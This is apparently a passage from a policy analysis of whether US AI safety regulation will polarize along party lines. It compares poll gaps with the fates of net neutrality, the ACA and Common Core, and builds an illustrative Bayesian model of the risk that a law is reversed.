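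**Trust in experts.** Republicans began to distrust news coverage of global warming before many of them rejected warming itself. Trump and Sacks are encouraging the same distrust of warnings about AI. This had not produced a clear partisan divide by mid-September. A Politico survey described in *Poll* sorted people by their 2024 presidential vote and found that 17% on each side thought AI would almost certainly destroy humanity. Its fieldwork ended on September 15, the day after Trump's posts. Some of the distrust comes from the left, where many critics think AI is overhyped. For now, distrust of experts makes it only slightly more likely that AI will follow the path of climate policy.

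**The Republican split.** More than a dozen Republican lawmakers told the news channel MS NOW that they take AI risks seriously, according to Raw Story's *Republican makes 'unusually broad break with Trump' on doomsday risk* (2026). This split makes AI less likely to become partisan the way climate policy did, but such splits can close quickly, as the one on climate did in the two years after Republicans nominated John McCain. Leicht argues in *AI & Jobs* that Republicans may find it hard to turn against AI because doing so would anger donors and voters from the technology industry, and because the party is in power while AI becomes more prominent.

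Fights over data centers bring environmental politics into AI policy. If AI safety groups join these fights, Republicans may come to see the groups as environmentalists. But the issue also gives many Republicans a reason to disagree with Trump about AI. *Trump's AI Force, and the hoax claim that fails* (Stan, 2026) reports a national poll in September that put Republican opposition to data centers at 47%. The fights could widen or narrow the partisan gap, depending on whether campaigners talk about emissions or about electricity bills and local control.

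### Did Biden turn Republicans against AI safety?

The evidence on voters suggests that the Biden administration's adoption of AI safety advocates' ideas was not enough by itself to create lasting Republican opposition. Some advocates believe it was, which is at best partly true of officials.

Trump canceled Biden's AI order on his first day back in office, but he canceled 77 other measures at the same time, so he may have been rejecting Biden's record as a whole. Republican officials were already less favorable to AI regulation than Democrats before Biden signed the order in October 2023, so the order didn't create their opposition, though it may have hardened it. *Local US officials' views on the impacts and governance of AI* found this gap in 2022 and 2023, including on policies about safety and fairness.

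Some Republican officials have supported similar ideas despite the order. Obernolte helped write the FRONTIER Act. John Thune, the leader of the Senate Republicans, worked with the Democrat Amy Klobuchar on a plan to make companies test for catastrophic risks and report them, according to Basu. In Utah, the Republican state legislator Doug Fiefia plans to reintroduce a bill that would require AI companies to publish safety protocols and report incidents (Keith (2026), in *Panelists Debate Federal Preemption as States Take Lead on AI Regulation*). He withdrew the bill earlier in 2026 and opposes broad federal preemption.

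Republican voters' support for AI regulation rose between July 2023 and August 2025, even though Biden's order might have been expected to lower it. Biden's name may have reduced Republican support for the order, but an unpopular sponsor can lower support for one measure without turning voters against AI regulation in general.

Opposition to AI safety rules is strongest among Trump and those around him, and much weaker among Republican voters. The Program for Public Consultation found that two months after Trump's order against state AI laws, a large majority of Republicans still wanted government tests of AI programs that make life-changing decisions. This is only somewhat reassuring, because Congress split over the environment several years before voters did.

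Polls taken after Trump's hoax posts show no collapse in Republican support for rules. In early October, most Republicans still wanted stricter regulation, and a third thought his administration wasn't taking AI risks seriously enough, according to Reuters' *Most US voters say Trump, Congress don't take AI risks seriously*. Among all voters, 62% thought AI could get out of control and threaten humanity's future, about the same share as in August 2025. If Republicans were 40% of the sample and the share of them who thought this had fallen by 10 points, the share among everyone else would have had to rise by about 7 points to keep the total steady.

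But a week after the posts, 53% of Democrats and 29% of Republicans called the risks of AI very serious, according to YouGov's *Many Americans expect big benefits from AI but concerns are rising quickly* (2026). Without an earlier poll on the same question, nobody can tell how much of this 24-point gap Trump created.

### What to watch through 2028

The competing explanations make different predictions about the next two years.

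| What to watch | If advocates' choices decide | If public attention decides | If the climate comparison is weak |
|---|---|---|---|
| Republican voters' support for AI rules | Falls for rules tied to Democrats, holds for rules with Republican sponsors | Falls for any prominent rule | Holds despite Trump's opposition |
| Votes in Congress | Republicans support prominent bills they helped write | Republicans support obscure provisions but oppose prominent bills | Both parties are divided |
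| AI safety bills in Republican states | Pass where local Republicans lead them | Stall as national attention grows | Pass with support and opposition in both parties |
| 2028 presidential primaries | Depends on which candidates advocates recruit | The parties' nominees take opposite sides | Critics of AI do well in both parties |

The FRONTIER Act could help separate the effect of sponsorship from that of public attention. If Trahan advances it alone, pollsters could describe the same provisions to all respondents but tell only some of them that Obernolte helped write the original bill. If his name substantially raises Republican support, advocates' choice of allies matters. Repeating the experiment as AI becomes more prominent would show whether a Republican sponsor still has influence when the public is paying more attention.

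The effect of Trump's hoax posts will be harder to isolate. They came just after a series of warnings from AI researchers and executives, and two weeks before his accord with the companies, so Republicans received conflicting messages within a month. The best available way to measure the effect is for the Program for Public Consultation to repeat its question about government tests. With samples like the one in February 2026, a drop in Republican support of more than about 5 points would be statistically significant. If the drop were largest among Republicans who follow politics closely, Trump's influence would be the most likely cause.

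The 2028 primaries could also change which party favors regulation. An analyst quoted by GZERO Media suggests watching whether a politician who emphasizes AI comes to dominate either party, as Trump did with trade. If Republicans nominated a critic of AI, their voters might support AI rules more, and the partisan gap could shrink or reverse.

A sharp fall in Republican support for AI regulation by 2028 would be strong evidence against the view that the climate comparison is weak. Stable support would be much weaker evidence for that view, because the partisan gap on climate also grew more slowly at first.

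## How well a poll gap predicts that a law will be reversed

A partisan gap in polls can fail as a warning in two ways. A large gap is a false alarm if the law survives, as AI laws may even if Republican support for AI rules collapses. A small gap is a miss if the law is reversed, which can happen even when voters in both parties like the law. The table counts a gap of 20 points or more as large and has one case of each outcome.

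| | Reversed | Survived |
|---|---|---|
| Large gap | Hit: Common Core school standards, which several states dropped (70% of Democrats and 43% of Republicans in favor in 2015, a gap of 27) | False alarm: the Affordable Care Act (91% of Democrats and at most 23% of Republicans favorable in early 2026, a gap of at least 68) |
| Small gap | Miss: federal net neutrality rules (55% of Democrats and 53% of Republicans in favor in November 2017, a gap of 2) | Correct all-clear: yearly school tests (80% of Democrats and 74% of Republicans in favor in 2016, a gap of 6) |

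None of these cases is as tidy as the table suggests.

### Net neutrality

Net neutrality rules stopped internet providers from blocking websites or charging them for faster delivery. The Federal Communications Commission (FCC) adopted the rules in 2015, under Obama, and voted to repeal them on December 14, 2017, under Trump. Three weeks before the repeal vote, Republican and Democratic voters hardly differed on the rules, according to Morning Consult's *Majority of Voters Support Net Neutrality Rules as FCC Tees Up Repeal* (2017). The commissioners nevertheless split 3–2 along party lines, HuffPost reported.

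The gap was larger, at 14 points, in a poll that had people read a briefing and the case for each side before answering. In the week before the vote, 89% of Democrats and 75% of Republicans in that poll opposed repeal, according to the Program for Public Consultation's *Overwhelming Bipartisan Majority Opposes Repealing Net Neutrality*. An analyst who treated a gap of 10 points or more as a sign of reversal would have predicted the repeal from this poll but not from the other.

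Public opinion had little influence on the decision because voters don't elect FCC commissioners and few people felt strongly about it. In a poll after the repeal, 45% of voters thought the FCC had done the wrong thing and 21% the right thing, which leaves about a third with no opinion. Most Republican voters continued to oppose the repeal, despite their party's position. The Program for Public Consultation's *Overwhelming Bipartisan Public Opposition to Repealing Net Neutrality Persists* reports that their opposition rose from 75% to 82%, though a 7-point change is close to what sampling error could produce. The FCC restored the rules in 2024, when Democrats controlled it, and a federal appeals court struck them down in January 2025.

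### The Affordable Care Act

Obama's 2010 health insurance law has divided the parties since it passed. In early 2026, 91% of Democrats viewed it favorably and 77% of Republicans unfavorably, according to *5 Charts About Public Opinion on the Affordable Care Act* (2024, since updated), from the health research group KFF. Republicans tried to repeal the law in 2017, when they held the presidency and both chambers of Congress. The last attempt failed in the Senate by 49 votes to 51, with three Republicans voting against it. A warning that the law was in danger would have been justified, even though the law survived.

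The effort to repeal the Affordable Care Act made the law more popular. KFF's *Tracking the Public's Views on the ACA* shows that opinion has been more favorable than unfavorable since 2017. One reason is that repeal would have taken away benefits that people knew they had. About half of Republicans think it is very important to keep the law's protections for people with existing medical conditions, though most dislike the law overall. An AI safety law would have fewer defenders of this kind because nobody could identify the disasters it had prevented.

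Congress has also weakened the law without repealing it. In 2025 it cut Medicaid, the public insurance program for people with low incomes, and let extra tax credits for buying insurance expire (KFF (2026)). In a September 2025 KFF poll, 92% of Democrats and 59% of Republicans wanted Congress to extend the credits, a gap of 33 points. By early November, five weeks into a government shutdown over the issue, 94% of Democrats and about 50% of Republicans did (KFF (2025)). In KFF's January poll, after the credits had lapsed, 89% of Democrats called this the wrong decision and 63% of Republicans called it the right one. The January question was different, but at most 37% of Republicans could have called the decision wrong, so the gap was at least 52 points.

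Most of this growth came during the fight or after it, too late to serve as a warning. The credits also had an end date, so their opponents could end them without passing a repeal. An AI law that expires unless Congress renews it would have the same weakness.

### Common Core and school testing

The Common Core is a set of standards for what students should learn in reading and math. State governors and education officials launched it in 2009, and 45 states had agreed to take part by 2011, according to Education Next's *Ten-year Trends in Public Opinion From the EdNext Poll*. The table shows how support fell among people who took a side. The 2018 row comes from Education Next's *EdStat*, recalculated to exclude people who took neither side.

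| Year | Democrats in favor | Republicans in favor | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2013 | 86% | 82% | 4 |
| 2015 | 70% | 43% | 27 |
| 2016 | 60% | 39% | 21 |
| 2018 | 63% | 43% | 20 |

The gap shrank between 2015 and 2016 because Democrats were also turning against the standards. An analyst who watched only the gap would have thought the risk of reversal was falling.

Common Core counts as a successful prediction only for the states that withdrew late. Indiana dropped the standards in March 2014, and Oklahoma and South Carolina followed within about three months. The last Education Next poll before Indiana's decision, in 2013, showed a partisan gap of 4 points. Florida replaced the standards in 2020, after years of large gaps. But most states kept the standards despite the same national gap, so it could not show which states would withdraw.

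Republicans objected to the name "Common Core" more than to the idea of shared standards. In 2016 Education Next asked a random half of its respondents about using "standards that are the same" across states, without naming the Common Core. Omitting the name raised support by 22 points among Republicans and 10 among Democrats, cutting the partisan gap from 21 points to about 9. A year later, 49% of Democrats and 32% of Republicans supported the Common Core by name, but 61% of Democrats and 64% of Republicans supported the same standards without the name (eSchool News, 2017). Pollsters could run this test on an AI law. If the gap were much larger when they named the law than when they only described it, the law would have become a party symbol, and legislators might be able to pass its contents again under another name.

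Federal law also requires states to test students in reading and math every year from third to eighth grade. Congress introduced this requirement in a law that George W. Bush signed in 2002, and kept it when it replaced that law in 2015. Education Next found support for the tests in both parties in 2016, even though only about half of teachers were in favor. The poll came after Congress had decided to keep the tests, so it did not predict that decision. But the same voters who divided over Common Core largely agreed on annual testing, which suggests that the Common Core gap did not come simply from a general Republican dislike of Washington's role in schools.

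### Where AI laws fit

Biden's AI order is most similar to net neutrality. Soon after he signed it, 69% of voters supported it, including 64% of Republicans, according to the AI Policy Institute's *Vast Majority of US voters of All Political Affiliations Support President Biden's Executive Order*. If Democrats and Republicans each made up 35% to 40% of the sample, about 76% or 77% of Democrats supported it, a gap of 12 or 13 points. Ipsos' *There's strong bipartisan support for Biden's executive order on AI* found that more than 70% of each party supported safety testing standards for AI systems, one of the order's main aims.

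A third poll, conducted in September 2023 by a policy center at Vanderbilt University, found that 76% of Democrats and 54% of Republicans wanted a new federal agency to regulate AI (VPA, 2023). That 22-point gap was large enough to count as a warning. An analyst who used this poll would therefore have predicted Trump's revocation of the order, but one who used the polls on the order and its contents would have missed it.

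The revocation of Biden's AI order shows that majority support among a president's own voters does not protect an order that the president can cancel alone. The head of an advocacy group told Fortune (2025) that federal agencies had frozen work on Biden's AI policies within days. The case does not show that Republican voters wanted the order gone, or that a law passed by Congress would be as easy to repeal.

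The poll gap has so far correctly predicted that state AI laws would not be reversed. In April 2025, a poll by Eichen and colleagues showed a 12-point partisan gap on strict AI regulation, and that July the Senate voted 99–1 against a moratorium on state AI laws. But the vote exaggerates how much senators agreed, because a proposal's supporters gain little by voting for it once it is certain to lose. Ted Cruz, who had championed the moratorium, voted to remove it, and only Thom Tillis voted to keep it, MeriTalk reported.

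Republican leaders and the White House also kept trying to override state laws. After failing twice to attach preemption to unrelated bills, they planned to add it to a package on children's online safety, according to PYMNTS's *White House, GOP Again Trying to Enact Federal Preemption of State AI Laws*. By late November 2026, the technology industry had had a series of setbacks on preemption, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026). State laws have survived these attempts, but they have faced a hostile federal government for less than two years.

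Colorado's law against algorithmic discrimination is the clearest example of an AI statute being reversed. State legislators passed it in 2024 and cut it back heavily in 2026, before most of it had taken effect (Brennen, 2026, *Where State AI Legislation Stands Half Way Into 2026*). Democrats controlled the legislature both times. A poll gap between the parties does little to help predict when a party will weaken its own law. In a state that one party controls, divisions within that party and pressure from industry are probably better guides.

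### How far policy follows opinion

Broad public support gives a policy only limited protection. In *The Democratic Deficit in the States* (2012), Jeffrey Lax and Justin Phillips estimated public support in every state for 39 policies, including on abortion, education and health care. National polls include too few people from small states, so they used a statistical model to combine poll answers with census data. States were more likely to have a policy if more of their residents wanted it, but policy matched the majority's view only about half the time.

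Lax and Phillips found that state policy matched public opinion better on issues that received more public attention. State policies were also more polarized than state electorates, because they followed ideology and party more closely than they followed residents' views on the policy. A Republican state government might therefore repeal an AI rule that most Republican voters in the state support. But Lax and Phillips compared states at one time, so their study does not show how often a state repeals a policy after opinion turns against it.

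Berry, Burden and Howell (2010), in *After Enactment*, tracked federal domestic programs created between 1971 and 2003. They found that a program was more likely to end or shrink if the parties' strength in Congress had changed since its creation. Net neutrality and Biden's AI order were also reversed after a change in power, in both cases a new president. Spending programs need regular funding, though, so Congress has more chances to end them than to repeal a safety rule.

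The early-warning argument also assumes that passing a law can turn voters against it. Bishin, Hayes, Incantalupo and Smith (2016) tested this on gay rights in *Opinion Backlash and Public Attitudes*. In online experiments, they told some participants about advances in gay rights and compared their attitudes with those of other participants. They also compared opinion before and after the Supreme Court's rulings on same-sex marriage in June 2013. They found no backlash among the public as a whole or among groups more likely to dislike gay people.

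These results are evidence against the idea that voters automatically turn against a new law, but they apply only partly to AI. Most people had firm views on same-sex marriage by 2013, and support was already rising. Views on AI rules are probably easier to change, as were views on the Green New Deal, which lost much of its Republican support within months of becoming prominent.

In a later book, Bishin and colleagues argued that organized leaders drove the resistance to gay rights by mobilizing people who were already opposed. If AI laws meet the same kind of resistance, a law could face a well-funded repeal campaign without any change in the partisan gap.

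### Votes, sponsors and party leaders as earlier signals

Party leaders gave a clear warning in each of the reversals that polls missed:

- The FCC adopted net neutrality by a party-line vote in 2015, almost three years before the repeal.
- The Republican National Committee passed a resolution against the Common Core in April 2013, 11 months before Indiana withdrew. In that year's Education Next poll, 82% of Republicans who took a side still supported the standards.
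- Trump signaled that he would cancel Biden's AI order soon after Biden signed it in October 2023, according to Fortune (2024). The Republican platform repeated the promise in July 2024, six months before he carried it out.

Opposition from party leaders can also fail to predict a reversal. No Republican in Congress voted for the final version of the Affordable Care Act, and the party's leaders spent years promising to repeal it, but Congress never did. Politicians risk little by promising repeal, and once a law has been reversed, it is easy to pick out the promises that mattered.

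Votes in state legislatures gave an early sign that AI was becoming partisan. In *Investigating the politics and content of US State artificial intelligence legislation*, Parinandi, Crosson and colleagues (2024) measured how differently Democrats and Republicans voted on AI bills, using 32 final votes from 2019 to 2022. The parties differed less on early AI bills than on most other bills, but by 2022 they differed more. Democrats and liberals were more likely to support bills that protect consumers, but votes on bills to promote the industry showed no clear party pattern.

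Thirty-two votes over four years is a small number, and the mix of bills may have changed. Many early AI laws only set up study groups or promoted the industry. Jacobson and colleagues listed 19 candidates for study among AI laws that states might have enacted in those years, but identified only five cases of actual regulation. Suppose the parties differ by 5 points on study groups and 60 points on regulation. If regulation goes from 10% of bills to 50%, the average gap between the parties rises from about 11 points to 33, even if no legislator changes their mind.

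Voters have not yet followed the partisan split in the votes. The partisan gap among voters on general support for regulation narrowed between 2023 and August 2025. But voters split on climate several years after Congress did, so the votes could still turn out to be an early warning.

State legislators were already dividing over AI a year before Biden's executive order. But Adam Thierer of the R Street Institute, a free-market think tank, said in the institute's *Trump pledges to ax Biden's AI executive order* that the order "quickly politicized this issue" and ended progress toward bipartisan laws.

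Democrats sponsored 173 of the 260 state AI bills introduced in 2025 by late June, Republicans sponsored 84, and only three were bipartisan (Dawson, Desouza and colleagues, 2025, *How different states are approaching AI*). Democrats also wrote most of the bills that would place strict duties on AI developers.

Bills that pass have more support from both parties. Brennen found that 32% of the AI laws enacted in 2025 had sponsors from both parties, as did 31% of those enacted in the first half of 2026. The share with primary sponsors from both parties fell from 11% to 7% (from about 17 laws to 8), but that difference could easily be chance. Dawson and colleagues used a different database, so comparing their figures with Brennen's can't show how much having sponsors from both parties helps a bill pass.

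Party support for AI laws varies by subject, so a law's subject matters more than the average across all AI laws. By July 2026, eight states under full Republican control and six under full Democratic control had passed laws that year on companion chatbots, which are AI programs that act as friends or partners. But the laws AI safety advocates care about most are safety laws for the most advanced AI models, and all three states that have them (California, New York and Illinois) are under Democratic control. This does not prove that Republican states oppose such laws, because they may pass fewer rules for business in general. Yet polls show small partisan gaps on many of the requirements in these laws. The Common Core looked similar in 2013, when Republican officials had turned against it but Republican voters had not.

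**Congress.** By mid-September 2026, the House Science Committee had approved 11 AI bills, but none had reached a vote of the full House (Saxena, 2026, *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*). The FRONTIER Act, which has safety rules for the most advanced models, was in another committee and had not had a hearing, so there was no recorded floor vote on it to compare with the polls.

The votes that do exist are easy to misread without knowing whether opponents think a bill goes too far or not far enough. In September the House voted 417–3 for a bill on the energy costs of data centers. Later that month all but four Democratic senators voted to block it, and it failed to advance by 57 votes to 43, according to CBS News' *Senate Democrats block House-passed data center bill aimed at addressing energy costs*. They rejected the bill because it was voluntary and they wanted a mandatory one.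 The shift among Democrats from near-unanimous support to a gap of about −90 points within weeks therefore didn't mean they had turned against regulating data centers.

AI bills in Congress still draw sponsors from both parties. Three Republicans and three Democrats backed the draft that became the FRONTIER Act and its companion bills, according to MeriTalk's *House Lawmakers Unveil AI Draft That Would Preempt Some State Laws*. In November, more than two dozen House members joined a new AI Safety and Innovation Caucus, led by two Democrats and a Republican, Lau and colleagues reported. If the FRONTIER Act's Republican co-author drops out, the change in sponsorship will be visible before Congress votes and probably before any poll shows a difference.

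Officials' votes are a better signal of whether a law will be reversed than their statements about AI's dangers. *Local US officials' views on the impacts and governance of AI* found that Democratic and Republican officials held fairly similar views of AI's impacts but differed more on what government should do about them.

### Why four cases cannot give a hit rate

Two numbers describe how well an alarm works:

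Hit rate = reversed laws that had a large gap ÷ all reversed laws

False-alarm rate = surviving laws that had a large gap ÷ all surviving laws

The table of four laws can't show how well a partisan gap predicts reversal, because each law was chosen to fill one cell. Choosing one law per cell always gives a hit rate and a false-alarm rate of 50%, as if the gap had no predictive value. Suppose that 100 of 1,000 laws are eventually reversed, and that 60 of those 100 and 180 of the other 900 had a large gap. The hit rate would be 60% and the false-alarm rate 20%, so the gap would be a useful signal, but a table with one law chosen for each cell would still show 50% for both.

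Famous cases are also unusual in that parties fought over them. Thousands of uncontroversial laws survive without anyone polling on them, and leaving those out makes false alarms look more common than they are.

Even a random sample of laws would need to be large. If 6 of 10 reversed laws had a large poll gap, the true share of reversed laws with a large gap could be anywhere from about 26% to 88%. Estimating that share to within 10 points would take about 100 reversals. If one law in ten is reversed, researchers would have to follow about 1,000 laws to get that many.

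A useful dataset would start with all the laws, agency rules and executive orders from a given period, or a random sample of them. For each measure, researchers would need a poll that described it neutrally and was taken at a fixed time, such as the first year after adoption. They would then follow every measure for perhaps ten years and record whether anyone repealed, revoked or severely weakened it. The people judging whether a measure had been severely weakened should not know the poll results, since a large gap might influence them.

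The researchers would also record how each party voted on the rule, what kind of rule it was and whether control of government later changed hands. If a law's opponents never gain power, they have little chance to reverse it, so its survival is weak evidence about whether the poll gap predicts reversal. The researchers could then check whether adding the poll gap improves a forecast based only on votes and party control. In the cases above, votes and leaders' statements often signaled polarization before the polls did, so the gap may add little.

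Polls are the hardest data to assemble for past laws, because pollsters mostly asked about controversial ones. For AI laws, researchers could start polling now by describing a random selection of recent ones to Democrats and Republicans. States enacted 159 AI laws in 2025 and 109 in the first half of 2026, by Brennen's count. If states reverse 5% of those 268 laws by 2030, there would be only about 13 reversals to study, so researchers would need to add laws on other technology issues, such as privacy and social media.

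## Adding the poll gap to an estimate of backlash risk

Nobody has measured how often a growing partisan gap precedes the reversal of a law, but anyone deciding whether to back an AI safety bill in 2027 still has to judge the risk. One way is to split the risk into parts, roughly estimate each, and see how much a poll should change the total. In the example below, a strong warning from polls adds only about 4 percentage points to the risk, about as much as a 20-point rise in the chance that the law's opponents will control the government.

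### The reversal formula

A law is in most danger when people who dislike it hold power, so the formula treats that situation separately:

P(reversal) = P(hostile control) × P(reversal | hostile control) + P(friendly control) × P(reversal | friendly control)

The vertical bar means "given". Control is hostile if opponents of the law hold all the offices they need to undo it. Friendly control covers everything else, including divided government. The danger under hostile control depends on whether the issue has polarized by then:

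P(reversal | hostile control) = P(polarized) × P(reversal | hostile and polarized) + P(not polarized) × P(reversal | hostile and not polarized)

Take these inputs, which are invented for illustration:

- The chance of hostile control is 40%.
- Under hostile control, the chance of reversal is 40% if the issue has polarized and 15% if it hasn't.
- Under friendly control, the chance of reversal is 3%.
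- The chance that the issue polarizes is 30%.

The risk under hostile control is then 0.3 × 40% + 0.7 × 15% = 22.5%. The total risk is 0.4 × 22.5% + 0.6 × 3% = 10.8%.

The 10.8% figure means little without a time period. If it is the risk of reversal over ten years, the law will probably last, but if it is a constant risk in each two-year Congress, the chance of reversal within ten years is about 44%. Ten years is a sensible period for a federal law because LegBranch's *The Likelihood of "Repealing Health Care"* reports that the risk of repeal for landmark laws rises for about five Congresses (ten years) after passage and then declines steadily.

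### Who can undo a law, and how often they do

The chance of hostile control depends on the kind of rule. A president can cancel an executive order alone, so only the presidency matters. Repealing a federal law takes both chambers of Congress and the president, or two-thirds of each chamber to override a veto. From January 2027, Democrats will have at least 259 House seats and 56 Senate seats, according to Lau and colleagues, which is short of two-thirds in both. Trump keeps his veto, but Landers (2026) reported in *Midterm voters rebuke Trump, handing Democrats both chambers of Congress* that he has also promised to work across the aisle. If he signed an AI safety law in 2027, Republicans could not repeal it before 2029 without Democratic votes, though his agencies could decline to enforce it.

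More institutions can undo a state law. The state's own legislature can repeal it, Congress can preempt it, and courts can strike it down. Democrats will hold 30 governorships, their first majority since 2011, which makes state repeal less likely. But Democratic control does not always protect these laws. Colorado's Democrats weakened their own law on algorithmic discrimination before any court had ruled on lawsuits from the Justice Department and Elon Musk's company xAI, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI Laws* (2026). The FRONTIER Act, as introduced, would itself have stopped states from adding their own rules on audits and incident reporting.

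For a state AI law, a 3% chance of reversal under friendly control may therefore be too low. Using 10% instead would raise the total from 10.8% to 15%, a larger increase than a strong poll signal would produce.

Party labels can also mislead. In 2026, an AI safety bill by Doug Fiefia, a Republican legislator in Utah, cleared a House committee without dissent. The Trump White House then wrote to the Republican leader of the state senate that it was "categorically opposed", and the bill died in that chamber, according to Broadband Breakfast's *White House Called His AI Bill 'Unfixable'* (2026). Fiefia later beat a sitting Republican senator in a primary by 69.5% to 30.5%. An analyst who counted Utah as simply hostile or simply friendly would miss either Fiefia's support or the White House's opposition.

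Past reversals are only a rough guide to the other inputs, because the rate depends on what counts as a reversal. The political scientist David Lewis found that 62% of the federal agencies created since 1946 had been terminated by 1997, and that political turnover was one of the main causes. Formally repealing a law is much harder. Ragusa's *Undoing Past Policies* describes a study of every bill introduced in Congress over 60 years, which found that repeals were less likely to pass either chamber than new laws, amendments, reauthorizations or spending bills. A new law can include something for many different members, but members voting on a repeal can do little more than accept or reject it.

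Unified control of government only weakly predicted repeal in that research. Repeals were more likely when the majority party was cohesive and had just returned to power after a long absence. By that standard, Republicans would be a moderate threat to an AI law in 2029. They are divided over AI, and if they won back Congress then, they would have been out of power there for only two years. In LegBranch's *When Does Congress Repeal Legislation?*, repeal also became less likely as the views of the House and Senate grew further apart.

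These results shouldn't be too comforting, for two reasons. First, Ragusa excludes other ways of undoing a law, such as amending it or cutting its funding. He thought the Inflation Reduction Act had a good chance of surviving the Congress that began in 2025, partly because it benefited companies in Republican districts. It survived, but Congress cut its clean energy tax credits that year. Second, the historical record may be out of date. The political scientist Eric Patashnik argues that theories about how new policies become entrenched come from a time when the parties were less polarized and competed less intensely, according to Brown University's *Backlash Politics in America's Disunited and Polarized State*.

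### Updating on a poll

A poll enters the formula through P(polarized). The rule for updating a probability on new evidence, known as Bayes' rule, is simplest with odds, which are the chance that something happens divided by the chance that it doesn't:

New odds = prior odds × likelihood ratio

The likelihood ratio is how often a signal appears for issues that go on to polarize, divided by how often it appears for issues that don't. Suppose the signal is that the partisan gap on an issue, in this case AI rules, has grown by a set amount. If this happens for 50% of issues that go on to polarize and 10% of issues that don't, the ratio is 5. If the figures are 40% and 20%, it is 2.

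A prior chance of 30% means odds of 0.3/0.7, or 0.43. A signal with a likelihood ratio of 2 doubles the odds to 0.86, which is a 46% chance. If 50% of polarizing issues and 90% of the others show no growth in the gap, a steady gap has a likelihood ratio of 0.5/0.9, or 0.56, and lowers the chance from 30% to 19%.

| Evidence | Hostile control | P(polarized) | P(reversal) |
|---|---|---|---|
| No poll | 40% | 30% | 10.8% |
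| Gap grows, ratio of 2 | 40% | 46% | 12.4% |
| Gap grows, ratio of 5 | 40% | 68% | 14.6% |
| Gap stays steady, ratio of 0.56 | 40% | 19% | 9.7% |
| Certain that the issue won't polarize | 40% | 0% | 7.8% |
| Certain that the issue will polarize | 40% | 100% | 17.8% |
| No poll, but opponents are likelier to win power | 60% | 30% | 14.7% |

In this example, the risk of reversal is 7.8% without polarization and 17.8% with it, so even perfect knowledge about polarization would keep the estimate within that range. Polarization matters only if opponents take power, which has a 40% chance, and it then raises the risk by 25 points. Each 10-point rise in P(polarized) therefore adds 1 point to the total (0.4 × 0.25 × 10). Each 10-point rise in the chance that opponents take power adds about 2 points, so someone with limited time would do better to study election forecasts before polls on AI.

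Polls become more valuable as opponents become more likely to take power. If they were certain to, the signal with a ratio of 5 would raise the risk from 22.5% to 32%, an increase of almost 10 points instead of 4. For a presidential order, polls are most worth checking when an opponent of the order seems about to win the presidency. Even then, polls may not give warning, since Trump canceled Biden's AI order even though most Republican voters had supported it.

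A small change in risk can also change a decision. Suppose a law provides 100 units of benefit, and its supporters can halve the chance of polarization by dropping a provision to win Republican sponsors. Dropping it loses 2 units of benefit. If the chance of polarization is 30%, halving it lowers the risk of reversal by 1.5 points and preserves 1.5 units of expected benefit, so they should keep the provision. After a signal with a ratio of 2, the chance is 46% and halving it preserves 2.3 units, so they should drop the provision, even though the poll raised the total risk of reversal by only 1.6 points. The poll is useful to supporters only if its result could change what they do.

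### Polarization that the law causes

Anyone forecasting whether a law will survive should count all polarization, whatever its cause. But when deciding whether to pass the law, legislators should count only the polarization it would add, because blocking it won't prevent a partisan split over AI that would happen anyway.

The analyst therefore needs two estimates of P(polarized), one with the law and one without it. If the chance of polarization is 30% with the law and 24% without it, the law adds 6 points. Those 6 points are a fifth of the 30%, which is the causal share of polarization, and the law's opponents can fairly count only that share against it.

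Polls can't show what would have happened if the law hadn't passed, but some evidence bears on it. Jacobson and colleagues found that agreement on AI in state legislatures faded as lobbying became better coordinated and AI became tied to subjects the parties already fought over. Those pressures would continue without any particular new law. On climate, the partisan gap grew most in years when no major limit on emissions was close to passing.

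In *Countermobilization*, Patashnik argues that sustained backlash needs a motive, the means to organize and an opportunity to fight, according to SoRelle's (2025) review of the book. For AI laws, the means and the opportunity mostly exist already. Companies have money and lobbyists, and they can appeal to courts, agencies, Congress and the states. A new law mainly adds a motive, which depends on what costs it imposes and on whom. A law that only asks five large developers to report incidents would add much less motive than one that makes every business test its hiring software.

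SoRelle questions whether Patashnik's definition of backlash is too broad, since groups routinely fight policies that cost them money. A company that lobbies against an audit rule because audits are expensive, for example, may raise the chance of reversal without changing any voters' views. The analyst should add that risk directly to the chances of reversal under hostile and friendly control, not to P(polarized).

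### The net value of a law

A law that polarizes AI policy could endanger other AI laws, including ones that nobody would otherwise have attacked. The full calculation is:

Net value = benefit of the law × P(survival) − added risk to other laws × value of those laws

P(survival) is 1 minus P(reversal), using the estimate of polarization with the law in place. If the other laws face the same political conditions, the added risk to them is:

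Added risk = P(hostile control) × (extra chance of reversal if polarized) × (polarization that the law adds)

With the inputs above, this is 0.4 × 0.25 × the added polarization. Suppose a proposed law would be worth 10 units if it lasted, and the other AI laws are worth 200 in total.

| Case | P(polarized) without the law | P(polarized) with it | Expected benefit | Cost to other laws | Net value |
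|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| The law changes little | 25% | 30% | 8.9 | 1.0 | 7.9 |
| The parties were splitting anyway | 65% | 70% | 8.5 | 1.0 | 7.5 |
| The law itself splits the parties | 25% | 75% | 8.5 | 10.0 | −1.5 |

The expected benefit is nearly the same across the cases, because most laws survive even when the issue polarizes. The law does more harm than good only if it makes polarization much more likely. If the chance of polarization without the law is 25%, the law would have to raise it above about 68%.

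The causal share matters when the parties were splitting anyway. In that case, the law accounts for only 5 percentage points of the 70% chance of polarization and is well worth passing. An analyst who blamed the law for the whole 70% would estimate the harm to other laws at 14 units, get a net value of −5.5, and wrongly conclude that the law was harmful.

Whether a law's net value is positive also depends on the value of the other laws that a backlash would put at risk. If those laws were worth 100 units instead of 200, even the law that splits the parties would have a net value of 3.5. A modest law that infuriates one party is therefore riskier where many good AI laws are already in force than where there are few.

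These figures can overstate or understate a law's value. A law repealed after five years still does five years of good, so counting only laws that survive understates the benefit. But if Congress would have passed a similar law two years later, passing it now adds only two years of protection. The value of other laws should include future ones that polarization might block. A law with convincing sponsors from both parties could make polarization less likely, which would help other laws pass.

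### Errors that distort the estimate

Lobbying and polls are not independent warnings, so multiplying their likelihood ratios can overstate the risk of backlash. Suppose a lobbying campaign against a law has a ratio of 3 and a growing gap has a ratio of 2. Multiplying them gives 6, which raises P(polarized) from 30% to 72% and the risk of reversal to 15%. But if the campaign pays for advertisements aimed at Republicans, it may widen the gap for a while whether or not the issue polarizes. The second ratio should therefore be based only on cases where a campaign has already happened. If the gap grows in 60% of those cases that polarize and 50% of those that don't, the second ratio is 1.2, the combined ratio is 3.6, and the risk of reversal is 13.9%.

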